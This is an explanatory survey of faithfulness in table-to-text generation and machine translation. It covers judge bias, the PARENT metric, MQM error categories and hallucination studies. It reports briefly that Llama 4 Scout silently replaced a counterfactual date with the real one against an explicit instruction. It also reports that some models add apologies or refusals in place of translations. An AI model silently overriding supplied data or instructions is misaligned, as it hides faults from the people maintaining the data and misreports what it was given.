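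The task itself may also make models less prone to error when the facts they are given conflict with what they remember. Sun and colleagues gave models the same conflicting facts in different tasks and found that the conflict mattered little when a model only had to copy a sentence from a passage. Putting triples into words is close to copying. Conflict causes more trouble in question answering, where a model may draw on its memory instead of the supplied document.

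Kochelka and colleagues also sorted the errors that Kimi found into six categories, which can overlap. The percentages below are shares of all outputs. Each range spans the values for inputs that the models took to be factual, fictional and counterfactual.

| Error | Example | Large models | Small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language, or triples left as they were | a Czech sentence where the task required English | 0.6–0.8% | 20.6–34.6% |
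| Hallucination | a general description of Austria in place of its made-up short name | 0.6–0.7% | 3.6–12.8% |
| Reversed relation | the character voices the actor | 0.4–0.8% | 2.6–2.9% |
| Missing information | a foundation stone, but not of which building | 0.3–0.5% | 7.1–9.7% |
| Wrong relation | "is a neurologist" for someone whose field is neurology | 0.7–1.3% | 4.1–6.1% |
| Wrong entity or value | Slovenia for Slovakia | 0.6–0.7% | 2.1–4.7% |

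Medium-sized models were in between, with hallucinations in 1.3–2.4% of outputs and language errors in 1.7–4.9%. Most of the small models' language errors were in Upper Sorbian, which they could barely write. The neurologist counts as an error only because the prompt ruled out even nearly certain inferences.

For medium and small models, hallucinations were roughly twice as common when the model interpreted the input as fictional or counterfactual as when it interpreted it as factual. No error category became steadily more common from factual to fictional to counterfactual inputs in all three size groups. None of the categories isolates the effect of memory. If a model replaces a false date with the true one, the error might count as a hallucination or a wrong value, and both categories also include mistakes unrelated to memory.

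Some individual outputs do show a model drawing on remembered facts. One counterfactual input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout, a medium-sized model from Meta, wrote the real year, 1620, although the prompt required it to preserve all dates exactly. The same model rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born. Both outputs are errors under the instruction. Someone maintaining the database would still find an open objection like the one about Kryl useful, but a silent change to 1620 would hide the fault in the data. The battle is also one of the best-known events in Czech history, so a model is likely to remember its date.

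Kochelka and colleagues then tried a stronger prompt, which warned the models that some inputs contradicted common knowledge and told them not to correct, hedge or refuse. If the models had often been correcting the data, this should have raised their scores. The average fell by only 0.012, and nearly half of the texts were identical to those from the earlier prompt.

### How the judge changed the result

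Kochelka and colleagues had a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, score the same texts. The penalty for counterfactual input was 0.177 by DeepSeek's scores, between three and four times the penalty by Kimi's. Anyone who used only DeepSeek could have concluded that false data clearly make models less faithful.

To decide which judge to trust, they tested five judges against labels they had written for 540 texts, which they had also used to improve the judges' prompt, and for 108 held-out texts. In the agreement scores below, 1 is again perfect, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones.

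| Judge | Agreement, 540 texts | Agreement, 108 separate texts | Identical scores, 108 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 48.1% |

They chose Kimi because Claude, which agreed best with them, would have cost too much for 100,000 texts. They had tuned the prompt on DeepSeek, but its agreement dropped sharply on the separate texts. Someone who saw only the first set of labels might still have chosen DeepSeek, since 81% of its scores there were within one point of the human ones. A judge can be roughly right most of the time and still be harsher on one kind of input, and that harshness then appears as a finding about the models when kinds of input are compared.

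The judges differed even more over the kinds of error. For inputs that the large models classified as counterfactual, DeepSeek found hallucinations in 10.7% of outputs and Kimi in 0.7%. It isn't clear why. Sun and colleagues warn that a judge's own knowledge can bias its verdicts, but when Kochelka and colleagues had DeepSeek classify the sentences it was scoring, it classified 45% of the counterfactual ones as factual. It also didn't mark down the sentences it classified as counterfactual much more than the human annotators did. In the GEM task, LLM judges found a smaller drop for false data than people did, so they don't always exaggerate its effect.

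Kimi is biased towards factual inputs. On the texts with human labels, it was more generous than the annotators by 0.35 points for factual inputs but only by 0.16 for counterfactual ones. The difference of 0.19 is about four times the penalty that Kimi found for false data, so the true penalty could well be zero. Subtracting the full difference would turn the penalty into a small advantage for false data, but that correction would be too large because the labelled texts included an unusually large share of bad outputs.

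## One sentence about highlighted cells in a table

A table usually holds far more than one sentence can express, so someone has to choose what the sentence should cover. In the ToTTo dataset, people made that choice in advance. Each example consists of a Wikipedia table, the titles of its page and section, and a few highlighted cells, and the model has to write one sentence describing those cells. The median table has 87 cells, with three of them highlighted (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, *ToTTo*, 2020).

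Parikh and colleagues built more than 120,000 training examples from existing Wikipedia sentences. For each example, annotators received a sentence and a table that seemed related to it. They highlighted the cells that supported the sentence and deleted whatever the table did not support. One sentence mentioned a runner's German under-23 title, but the table listed only her international competitions, so the annotators deleted that detail. They also replaced "she" with the runner's name, Gabriele Becker, which was in the page title. The edited sentence is the reference that evaluators compare with a model's output.

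The highlighting splits the input in two. The output must express the highlighted cells, just as the restaurant description had to express every fact on its list. The rest of the table and the titles are context, which the model may use but need not report. It often cannot do without them. In a sample of 100 reference sentences, 82% relied on the page title, 21% required some reasoning and 13% compared cells. One sentence sums up an American football player's "eleven NFL seasons", and the only way to get the eleven is to count the rows. (Another 12% needed background information, so even these cleaned references may not always follow strictly from the table.)

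### Judging one sentence against two inputs

This medal table comes from *Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020), with one column left out. Suppose the highlighted cells are the two in bold.

| Nation | Gold medals | Silver medals | Bronze medals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Mexico** | **2** | 3 | 1 |
| Colombia | 1 | 3 | 0 |

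Van Deemter's categories then give two verdicts on each output, one for each choice of input.

| Output | Against the highlighted cells | Against the whole table |
|---|---|---|
| "Mexico won two gold medals." | well matched | too weak |
| "Mexico won two gold medals, one fewer than Canada." | too strong | too weak |
| "Mexico won two gold medals and four silver." | too strong | contradictory |
| "Mexico won two gold medals, its best result ever." | too strong | independent |
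| "Mexico won three silver medals." | independent | too weak |

Neither column is much use alone. The correct comparison with Canada falls in the same category as the wrong number of silver medals when both are judged against the highlighted cells. The ideal sentence is too weak when judged against the whole table, as almost any single sentence would be, so that column doesn't separate it from the sentence that leaves out the gold medals.

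A better test applies each of van Deemter's two questions to a different part of the input. The whole table, with its titles, should entail the output, and the output should entail the highlighted cells. The first two outputs pass this test and the other three fail. A reader could still object to the second output, because someone who wanted a comparison could have highlighted Canada's gold medals too.

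The human evaluation by Parikh and colleagues came close to this test. Judges checked whether the table or a reference supported everything in an output, and what share of the highlighted cells the output covered. For the best model of 2020, 76.2% of outputs were fully supported, and its outputs covered 89.0% of the highlighted cells. Human references scored 93.6% and 94.8%. Some of the model's errors were miscounts, such as eight races in a motorcycle season that had six. The model had received only the highlighted cells with their headers and titles, so it had no rows to count. But when Parikh and colleagues supplied the whole table, the scores fell sharply.

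### Errors that start in the input

The cells can be poorly chosen. Three annotators picked exactly the same cells for only 74% of the examples. Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter looked for errors caused by poor cell choices in ToTTo's tables about politics, in *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024). They trained two versions of T5, an older language model, and annotated 754 outputs from each. For the larger version, 60% of outputs had no error, 29% only left something out and 11% contained a factual error.

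Many of the factual errors came from the input. In a table about a referendum in Minnesota, the highlighted cells included the percentages 53.84 and 46.16 but not the labels "no" and "yes". The smaller T5 wrote that 53.84% of voters had approved the amendment, when they had rejected it. The word "approved" contradicts the full table, but it is only an unsupported guess if judged by the highlighted cells alone. When Sundararajan and colleagues added the labels, the model correctly reported a defeat. Other tables had several candidates and their votes in a single cell, or a column headed only "±". If the title named a candidate who had lost, the models often wrote that this candidate had won.

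Sundararajan and colleagues fixed the inputs by hand and ran the models again. On 210 inputs, the smaller T5's errors fell from 134 to 51. On 40 of the hardest inputs, errors by Llama 2 13B, a newer model from Meta, fell from 45 to 11. They had chosen the inputs because T5 made errors on them, so any change of wording might have removed some of T5's errors. This worries me less for Llama 2, because its errors played no part in the choice.

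After the repairs, the number of Llama 2 13B outputs whose only fault was an omission rose from four to eight on the 40 hard inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues leave the cause open, but part of the increase may come from how they counted. They recorded an output with both a factual error and an omission only as an error, so if a repair removed the error, the output would then count as an omission.

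*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) reports that marking the faulty cells in a table had a small and uncertain effect on accuracy, but repairing them helped much more when the model could use code.

### References with facts that the table lacks

Parikh and colleagues had annotators clean the references because those in earlier datasets often included information the data didn't support. In WikiBio, for example, the references are text from Wikipedia biographies, automatically paired with the articles' fact boxes. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019), Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each reference contained only what a reader could infer from the box. By majority vote, 62% of the references contained more than that. Agreement among the workers was modest (0.30, where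 1 is perfect), partly because they differed over what a reader could reasonably infer.

One of these boxes gives the name, dates, birthplace and occupation of Michael Dahlquist, a drummer born in Seattle. It lists his musical genre as "Male", so the data contain errors too. The reference adds that he played in the band Silkworm, which is true, but a model that has only the box cannot infer it.

Such references distort evaluation. BLEU, long the standard automatic measure, scores an output by the word sequences it shares with the reference. It gave 0.79 to a sentence that put Dahlquist in the Grateful Dead and 0.73 to one that called him a drummer from Seattle, Washington. The false sentence scored higher because it named a band in the same place as the reference did. Divergent references probably also distort training, since a model trained on them learns to name a band whether or not the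 data contain one. Crowdworkers, who were told to mark down additions even if true, preferred the best system's sentences to the references.

### The PARENT metric

Dhingra and colleagues proposed a metric that compares the output with both the reference and the table. They called it PARENT, for "Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table". An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. For each n-gram g, a weight w(g) estimates how likely the table is to entail it. In the simplest version, w(g) is the share of its words that occur anywhere in the table. The metric has three ingredients:

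- Precision (P) is the average credit of the n-grams in the output. An n-gram earns 1 if the reference also contains it, and w(g) if not.
- Recall against the reference (R_ref) is the total weight of the reference's n-grams that the output contains, divided by the total weight of all its n-grams. "Silkworm" has a weight of 0, so leaving it out costs nothing.
- Recall against the table (R_table) is the share of each table entry's words that the output contains in the same order, averaged over the entries.

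The score is then

R = R_ref^(1−λ) × R_table^λ

PARENT = the F1 score of P and R

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much coverage of the table counts. The full metric averages P and R_ref over n-grams of one to four words, but single words are enough to show how it works. Suppose that the table has three entries, "Dahlquist", "Seattle" and "drummer", that the reference is "Dahlquist was a Silkworm drummer", and that λ is 1/2.

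| Output | P | R_ref | R_table | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dahlquist was a jazz drummer" | 4/5 | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.81 |
| "Dahlquist was a Seattle drummer" | 5/5 | 2/2 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| "Dahlquist was a Silkworm drummer" | 5/5 | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.90 |

For the first output, R is the square root of 1 × 2/3, or 0.82, and PARENT is 2 × 0.8 × 0.82 / (0.8 + 0.82) = 0.81. A comparison with the reference alone could not distinguish the first two outputs, because each shares four of its five words with the reference.

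The third output gets full precision although nothing in the table supports "Silkworm". Dhingra and colleagues accepted this because a system was very unlikely to produce the same extra fact as the reference. That was reasonable in 2019, but a current model may well have been trained on Dahlquist's Wikipedia article and could produce the band's name without finding it in the table.

For ToTTo, Parikh and colleagues changed one part of the metric, R_table, to count only the highlighted cells. Precision still uses the whole table, so the split is the same as in the combined test above.

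PARENT is good at ranking systems. Across four WikiBio systems, its correlation with human preferences was 0.91, compared with 0.55 for BLEU. But for pairs of individual sentences, its scores matched human preferences only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also ignores which row a word comes from. "Mexico", "3", "gold" and "medals" all occur in the medal table, so PARENT would not penalize those words in a sentence giving Mexico three gold medals, even if the 3 came from another country's row.

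Similarity to the reference and support from the table can move in opposite directions. Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, tested small open models on 500 ToTTo examples. The best model without extra training was LLaDA, which starts from a masked sentence and fills it in over several steps. Adding five examples to its prompt raised its BLEU score from 11.3 to 22.0 out of 100 but lowered the average probability that the input entailed its output from 0.78 to 0.52.

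One of their cases suggests a reason. The input gave a year (2016), a film (*Kids in Love*) and a role (Evelyn), and the reference named the actress, Alma Jodorowsky. The input didn't contain her name, probably because it was in the title of the Wikipedia page. LLaDA wrote that Maisie Williams had played the part. Leaving out such context turns a clean reference into a divergent one, and if the sentences in the prompt name actors whom their inputs don't mention, a model will learn to do the same. Parikh and colleagues saw something similar in 2020, when a model named the right actor if given the page title but invented a "Harris" without it.

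The automatic check also had trouble with such cases. LLaDA again invented an actor for another film, and the NLI model assigned a probability above 0.999 to a contradiction, although the input named no actor.

### Totals, rankings and comparisons

Chen and colleagues built the LogicNLG dataset because readers of a table often want to know something that no cell contains. The model receives a table and its title, with no highlighted cells, and has to write a sentence that the table entails, such as "Canada obtained 1 more gold medal than Mexico." This sentence follows from the table, as the task requires, though it would count as an addition if the model could only repeat what the cells state. It is too weak in van Deemter's sense, but that is not an error here because the task doesn't ask for a description of the whole table.

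The second of his two questions therefore does not apply, and the typical failure is a wrong calculation or comparison. "Canada won two more gold medals than Mexico" mentions nothing from outside the table but is still false. Chen and colleagues point out that such comparisons are difficult for models that write from left to right. In "Colombia has 2 more silver medals than Canada", the "2" comes before "Canada", so the model has to compute the difference before it has written which country it is comparing Colombia with. Current models can do the calculation before writing the sentence.

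A checker that looks up each fact in the table fails on such sentences. It rejects the true sentence "Colombia has 4 medals in total" because no cell gives Colombia's total, which has to be added up (1 + 3 + 0 = 4). Chen and colleagues instead translated each sentence into a small program and ran it on the table. They also used an NLI model trained on tables. They considered both methods error-prone, with the program more sensitive to mistakes in calculation and the NLI model more sensitive to mistakes in meaning.

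The related dataset *Logic2Text* (2020) supplies the calculation along with the table, so the model only has to put it into words. Someone has again chosen the content in advance, and both of van Deemter's questions apply as they did in the restaurant example.

In *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026), Eida, Anand and colleagues study sentences with words such as "all", "most" and "no", whose truth depends on many rows. "Most A are B" is true if more than half of the A are B. In a sample of five patients from one of their tables, three are over 60, and two of those three don't smoke. So "Most patients over 60 are non-smokers" is true of the sample, but replacing "most" with "all" makes it false.

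Four open models each wrote up to 20 such statements about each of 100 invented tables, and Eida and colleagues checked the statements by running code that a language model had written. At least 99.5% of each model's statements referred only to things in the table, so an evaluator who looked only for invented names and values would have found almost nothing wrong. But only 48.7% of the statements from Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, were true, compared with 90% or more for the two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI.

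A sentence can be true by this standard and still mislead readers. If nobody in a table is over 90, "all patients over 90 smoke" is true in classical logic, and a program that checks for exceptions will find none. But most readers would take the sentence to mean that the table includes patients over 90.

### What recent models get wrong

Models may have seen older Wikipedia tables in training, so Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025), in *FreshTab*, collected tables from February to May 2025, after the models' training data ended. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,000 sentences by four open models about a mix of sport, politics, culture and other topics. Adding up the counts for the four models gives 480 errors:

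| Error type | Errors |
|---|---|
| Incorrect (contradicts the table) | 269 |
| Misleading in context | 66 |
| Not checkable from the table | 55 |
| Other, such as grammar or relevance | 90 |

The models contradicted the table about five times as often as they added something that nobody could check. One model wrote that the film *Bird* had won the most awards at a festival, but the table listed only the awards for *Bird*. The model had apparently mistaken a list of one film's awards for a list of every film's awards. Crowdworkers sometimes used "incorrect" and "misleading" interchangeably, so the division between those two rows is imprecise. Each model made between 30 and 38 errors of these two types combined per 100 sentences.

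The models could choose what to write about, so they could avoid difficult claims. They made fewer errors on new tables than on tables from an older LogicNLG-based test with the same mix of topics. Onderková and colleagues attribute this partly to simpler sentences, such as "France is in qualifying group D." A low error count may therefore result as much from choosing easy claims as from skill at describing the table.

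These models are no longer current, but wrong numbers remain common in longer texts. In *MM-ReportBench*, Lin and Tang (2026) had 20 models write whole reports from tables, which also required the models to select the content. They found numerical hallucinations in 38.5% of the reports. Each report contains many numbers, so the share of false numbers is probably much lower. Unlike BLEU, their scoring rewards a true and useful finding even if the reference doesn't include it.

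The mistake can also come before any arithmetic. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) classified Gemini 2.5 Flash's wrong answers to questions about real-world tables and traced 23.2% of them to faulty data conversion, for instance when the model's code misread a date that began with the day or treated "1,234,567" as text.

Omission becomes an error again when the user's request specifies which rows to include, as highlighting does for cells. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) counts it as an error if a model misquotes a cell or leaves out part of a required subset, such as "all teams with more than 5 wins". In one case, a model had to list every row of a table that had no highlighted cells, and it missed one, dated 23 October.

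## Translating a sentence without adding or losing anything

Every part of the source matters in translation, so nobody highlights the parts to include. The translation should convey everything in the source and nothing else, so van Deemter's two entailment questions seem to fit the task exactly. Suppose the source is "Newt Gingrich came in second with 32 percent." In van Deemter's categories, a Spanish version that leaves out the percentage is too weak, and one that calls the result surprising is too strong. A good translation and its source entail each other, so anyone who understands both languages and believes one sentence must also believe the other.

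Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *HalOmi*, tried a two-way entailment test on real translations, using a multilingual NLI model. For major languages such as German and Spanish, it was among the better ways of detecting omissions. For languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Kashmiri, it did hardly better than chance. A better NLI model might solve that problem, but for some sentences entailment is the wrong test even with a good model.

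### Questions, forced choices and false sources

A question such as "Where is the station?" is neither true nor false, and neither is a command, so they entail nothing and nothing entails them. One can adapt the test to require that the same answers settle a question and its translation, or that the same actions carry out a command and its translation, but this ignores tone. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) lists a translation of an online complaint that begins "At least give us an option to see the newest comments first". The Italian version drops "at least" and opens with "per favore", meaning "please". The same change to the website would satisfy both versions, but the translation turns a grumble into a polite request.

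The target language can also force a choice that the source leaves open. Mandarin has separate everyday words for a mother's brother and for a father's older and younger brothers, so someone translating "My uncle is a doctor" into Mandarin normally has to pick one. The result is too strong, because the English sentence doesn't entail it. It would be harsh to call this an error if the translator had no natural way to avoid it. Someone translating from Mandarin into English loses the distinction unless they write "my mother's brother", which would sound odd in most conversations.

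The context often shows which translation is right, and choosing a different one is then an error. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied English test questions that had been machine-translated into other European languages. In one question, "wrong" meant morally wrong, but the French version used "faux", which means factually incorrect. A model answered the question correctly in English and incorrectly in French. Across the tests, translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points.

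Test questions also show why a translator must leave falsehoods alone. Most of the options in a multiple-choice question are supposed to be wrong, and a translator who corrected one would ruin the question. How to handle misprints is less clear. One science question had "terrestrial plants" where the writer evidently meant "planets", and the German translation kept the mistake. Thellmann and colleagues count this as a fault in the source, not the translation, although a human translator might have asked the client about it. In another question, the Danish version tidied up the clumsy phrase "rate of speed", and they didn't count that as an error either.

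Annotators don't always keep the two kinds of fault apart. Professional translators checked 225 of the translated items, and about 8% of the passages they marked as wrong coincided with places where the English was already odd. For Mistral-Large, a language model that did the same job, the share was 14%. (Some of those passages may contain a new error as well.)

### How annotators mark errors

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a widely used scheme for judging translations. Annotators highlight each error, assign it a category and rate its severity. Many of the categories concern grammar, style or punctuation. The "accuracy" categories concern the relation between source and translation. The main ones are below, with examples from imaginary Spanish translations of the sentence about Gingrich, translated back into English.

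| Category | Problem | Example | What the annotator highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | The translation contains something that the source doesn't | "came in a surprising second with 32 percent" | "surprising", in the translation |
| Omission | The translation lacks something that the source contains | "came in second" | "with 32 percent", in the source |
| Mistranslation | The translation gives part of the source the wrong meaning | "came in third with 32 percent" | "third", in the translation |
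| Untranslated text | Part of the source is still in the original language | a Spanish sentence containing the English words "came in second" | those words, in the translation |

Annotators mark omitted words in the source text because those words don't appear in the translation. Marking where they belong in the translation would not record which words are missing or how many. Readers who don't know the source language are unlikely to notice an omission, because the translation can still read as a complete sentence, as "Gingrich came in second" does.

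An automatic method can also separate additions from omissions. Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026), in *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, compare every word in one text with the words in the other. A word's score is 1 minus its similarity to its closest counterpart. A high score suggests an addition if the word is in the translation and an omission if it is in the source. Guessing would rank an omitted or added word above an ordinary one 50% of the time. For English–German, one version of the method did so about 87% of the time for omitted words and 88% for added words. For Japanese–Chinese, the figures were 80% and 78%.

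Additions and omissions correspond roughly to van Deemter's "too strong" and "too weak". Mistranslation is much broader, since it covers contradictions as well as content that is merely different. Some versions of MQM also include overtranslation and undertranslation, for words that are more or less specific than the original. Undertranslation covers "dog" for "poodle", as well as looser wording such as "above 21 degrees".

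In practice, people apply these categories inconsistently. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared separate rounds of human annotation of the same translations. On a scale where 1 means annotators always gave overlapping passages the same category, agreement was 0.37 for mistranslations, 0.36 for omissions and 0.26 for additions. It was only 0.12 for untranslated text, though that might seem the easiest error to spot. Perhaps annotators disagreed about which names and technical terms should stay in the original language.

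A formula turns the marked errors into a score. In the version that Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026), in *LQM*, adapted from MQM, a minor error costs 1 point, a major one 5 and a critical one 25. The score is

100 × (1 − total penalty / number of words in the translation)

or zero if that is negative.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) is simpler. Annotators still highlight errors and rate them as minor or major, but they don't sort them into MQM's categories, except that missing content has its own label. They then score the whole translation themselves instead of using a formula. This is faster and cheaper, but ESA data doesn't show whether a highlighted passage was an addition or a mistranslation. The label for missing content isn't very dependable. Human agreement on it was 0.20 in the ESA data that Almaghout and colleagues examined.

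### Telling a hallucination from a mistranslation

Dale and colleagues needed a finer distinction than MQM offers. They define a hallucination as content completely unrelated to the source, which follows the older usage in translation research, but they apply the term to single words as well as whole sentences. To decide whether a wrong word was a hallucination or just a mistranslation, their annotators asked three questions about it and the source word it might have come from:

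1. Do the two words belong to the same general category of meaning?
2. Do their meanings have any connection?
3. Is there a reasonable theory of how one led to the other?

A wrong word counted as a hallucination only if the answer to all three questions was no. Writing "third" for "second" is therefore a mistranslation, because both are ranks. Writing "Norwegian" for "Italian" is also a mistranslation, although Ji and colleagues would call it an intrinsic hallucination.

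The answer to the third question depends on what the annotator can imagine. In one English source, an ice hockey player had two goals and two assists in Washington's 5–3 win over the Atlanta Thrashers. The Chinese translation roughly means that he once won two awards at a competition in Atlanta, but did not receive any awards. The annotators marked only the second half as a hallucination. Presumably they could imagine how "2 goals" had become "two awards", but not where the claim that he received none came from. In the source, they marked most of the match details as omitted.

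Dale and colleagues graded both hallucinations and omissions by length:

- Word-level: one or two words.
- Partial: at least three words, but not the whole sentence.
- Full: everything, except perhaps one or two words.

They acknowledge that this measures the number of words and not the damage done. One Spanish translation left out "in a way" from a sentence about televisions made "in a way to please the general public", and lost nothing important. An Arabic translation left out "trusted to" from the statement that Germans "aren't trusted to have many" submarines, which turned a remark about trust into one about what Germans can obtain. The harmless omission gets the higher severity grade because it is three words long and the harmful one is two.

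The annotators covered 18 translation directions, between English and eight other languages and between Spanish and Yoruba, both ways in each case. In every direction, at least 3% of the translations contained a hallucination and at least 17% contained an omission. At least 1% were full hallucinations, and at least 5% were full omissions.

Those figures are weak evidence of how often a user would have met such errors, even in 2023. Dale and colleagues picked some of the translations at random, favoured suspicious ones for another part of the sample, and filled the rest with those that automatic detectors scored worst. They also used the smallest version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages, and gave it untidy text such as comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They made these choices because strong models of this type rarely hallucinate or omit anything, so a random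 sample would have contained too few errors to study.

### What language models add

Unlike NLLB-200, which can only translate, a general language model can also explain, comment and refuse. Vasileva and Sim, of the commercial machine translation provider Language Weaver, found that language models were adding kinds of material that their quality checks had been missing. They call all of it "overgeneration" and distinguish four degrees.

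| Degree | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | endless repetition | the Italian word for "wait", over and over |
| Detached | all or nearly all of the output is absent from the source | an apology for not translating a sentence with a swear word in it |
| Partially detached | a good part of the output is absent from the source | "Translation into Italian:" in front of the translation |
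| Minimally detached | a couple of plausible extra words | "North Korea's" in place of "its" |

The apology may contain nothing false, and the words "Translation into Italian:" are true, but both are errors because the output should contain only what the source's author wrote. One model, asked to translate "1/3" into Japanese, replied that the fraction needed no translation and then offered a Japanese version anyway. Vasileva and Sim count this reply as detached too.

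The more obvious failures still occur in commercial systems. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested systems from five providers on translating sentences about a pandemic between English and 36 other languages. They allowed for blank output, refusals, repeated strings and text in the wrong language. OpenAI's content filters also blocked some harmless translations. An aid worker can at least tell from a blank output that the translation failed.

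Small additions are harder to notice. In the "North Korea's" example, the English sentence is a warning that the acceleration of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" threatens world peace. The Dutch translation replaces "its" with "North Korea's", although Dutch has a word for "its". The translation is false if the preceding text was about Iran. Even if the text was about North Korea, which would make the translation true, it names a country where the author used a pronoun. Vasileva and Sim remark that this could be politically insensitive.

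Other additions in their English–Italian data look like advertising. A view of the sea became "breathtaking", and a large screen became "large and bright". Van Deemter's annotators overlooked such sales talk in advertisements, but there is less reason to overlook it here, because readers take a translation as a record of what the author wrote. A customer who bought the device in Italy could complain that the screen isn't bright, though the seller never said it was.

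Vasileva and Sim tried to catch such additions with a program that matches the words of a translation to those of the source. It raised an alarm whenever two or more consecutive words in the translation had no match. They tested it on 197 translations. Human annotators had found overgeneration in 22 of them, and the program caught 17 of these. It missed the other five, which each had only one extra word. It also raised 59 false alarms, so more than three quarters of its alarms were wrong. In one, the translator had needed three Italian words for "get". In another, "keeping our fingers crossed" had become "we keep our fingers crossed and hope", and Vasileva and Sim were unsure whether the extra words should count.

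### When an addition is good translation

Human translators often add words on purpose. They call it explicitation when they spell out something the source left implicit to help new readers follow it. Vasileva and Sim found that language models do this too. In Italian translations from 2025, the government architect of "NSW" became the architect of New South Wales, and an 83-hour wait in "A&E" became a wait in the *pronto soccorso*, the usual Italian term for an emergency department. "Al's was around the corner" became "Al's shop was around the corner".

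They regard these as good translations, and translators who checked them agreed. Dale and colleagues' annotators were stricter in a similar case. The full source of the Gingrich sentence calls him a former "Speaker of the House", and the Spanish translation has "Cámara de Representantes", or House of Representatives. The annotators marked "de Representantes" as a hallucination. Few Spanish readers would object to the phrase, and it doesn't seem to be a hallucination by the three questions either, since it is easy to see how "House" led to "Representatives".

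A fair way to sort these cases is by whether the source and its surrounding text entail the added words. This resembles the test for the highlighted table, with the surrounding text in place of the other cells. "New South Wales" passes because it is what "NSW" stands for. In another example, "Biden's DOJ" became "Biden's Department of Justice", which passes because the original passage had already given the department's full name. Al's "shop" passes only if the context shows that Al's is a shop. "North Korea's" also depends on the preceding text. "Breathtaking" would probably fail in any context.

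An addition can pass this test and still not belong in the translation. A lawyer may want a contract to stay as vague as the original, and a diplomat may have had reasons to write "its". The person who orders the translation is best placed to decide, by specifying who will read it and whether the translator may expand abbreviations or convert units. Converting feet to metres is helpful in a travel guide if the numbers change too. Thellmann and colleagues found a maths problem whose Slovenian version changed feet to metres, which made the calculation wrong.

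Vasileva and Sim point out that the models had not weighed the type of text, the client's instructions and the audience as a human translator would. Without such instructions, the decision falls to whoever writes the annotation guidelines, and to individual annotators. The Dutch sentence about North Korea has 20 words, so by Magdy and colleagues' formula it would score 100 if annotators accepted the addition, 95 if they judged it a minor error, 75 if major and 0 if critical.

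Vasileva and Sim count only three of the 59 false alarms as explicitation in the strict sense, so few of the additions in these data can be excused as explicitation. But those translations date from 2023, and newer models may use explicitation more often. Vasileva and Sim say only some models are good at it, and they don't report how often the 2025 models used it.

### What recent evaluations have counted

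Magdy and colleagues had six language models translate sentences from television dialogue between English and seven Arabic dialects. (Two of the dialects served only as sources.) Annotators who were native speakers of each dialect marked 6,113 errors in a sample of the output. Sorted by MQM category, these were the shares:

| MQM category | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 60.1% |
| Addition | 7.4% |
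| Omission | 5.8% |
| Undertranslation | 2.1% |
| Overtranslation | 1.1% |
| Untranslated text | 0.9% |
| Grammar, style, terminology, spelling and others | 22.5% |

It would be natural to conclude that the models got the meaning wrong in most cases. But Magdy and colleagues found that annotators had used "mistranslation" as a catch-all for anything that did not fit elsewhere. They therefore devised a more detailed scheme, LQM, and sorted the errors again. The counts for 13 of its categories add up to exactly the 3,673 errors that MQM had labelled as mistranslations, which makes it possible to see what that label had covered:

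| Problem | Errors | Share of "mistranslations" |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic or the wrong dialect | 1,443 | 39% |
| Unknown, ambiguous or easily confused words | 731 | 20% |
| Names and transliteration | 687 | 19% |
| Idioms, proverbs and metaphors | 289 | 8% |
| Pronouns | 268 | 7% |
| Speech acts, forms of address and similar | 255 | 7% |

Errors in the largest group don't necessarily involve any loss of meaning. If the task requires Moroccan Arabic but a model translates an English sentence into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that newspapers use, the translation may be true in exactly the same circumstances as the source. Without this group, mistranslations would be 36% of all errors instead of 60%. The last group includes 104 errors in which the translation performed the wrong speech act, and a test for two-way entailment would miss some of these.

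LQM also divides the 453 additions into 263 ordinary additions and 190 hallucinations. These finer divisions are less certain than the broad ones, because two annotators who marked the same translations agreed fairly well on the broad type of error but considerably less on the exact one. The material was also deliberately difficult, so the shares may not hold for easier text, such as news translated from English into German.

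The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main competition. Wastl and colleagues counted the omissions that professional translators had marked in the 2024 entries for English–German and Japanese–Chinese. Omissions made up 0.2% of the characters in one language pair and 1.1% in the other. Even a very short omission can matter, since dropping the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Such low rates make automatic detection difficult, because even a fairly accurate detector will raise many false alarms when nearly every word is correct.

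The 2025 competition was larger, covering 60 systems and 30 language pairs, with human evaluation for half of the pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Professional annotators used ESA for all but two of the evaluated pairs, so for most pairs the results can't show how many errors were additions and how many were mistranslations, even though the annotators highlighted both.

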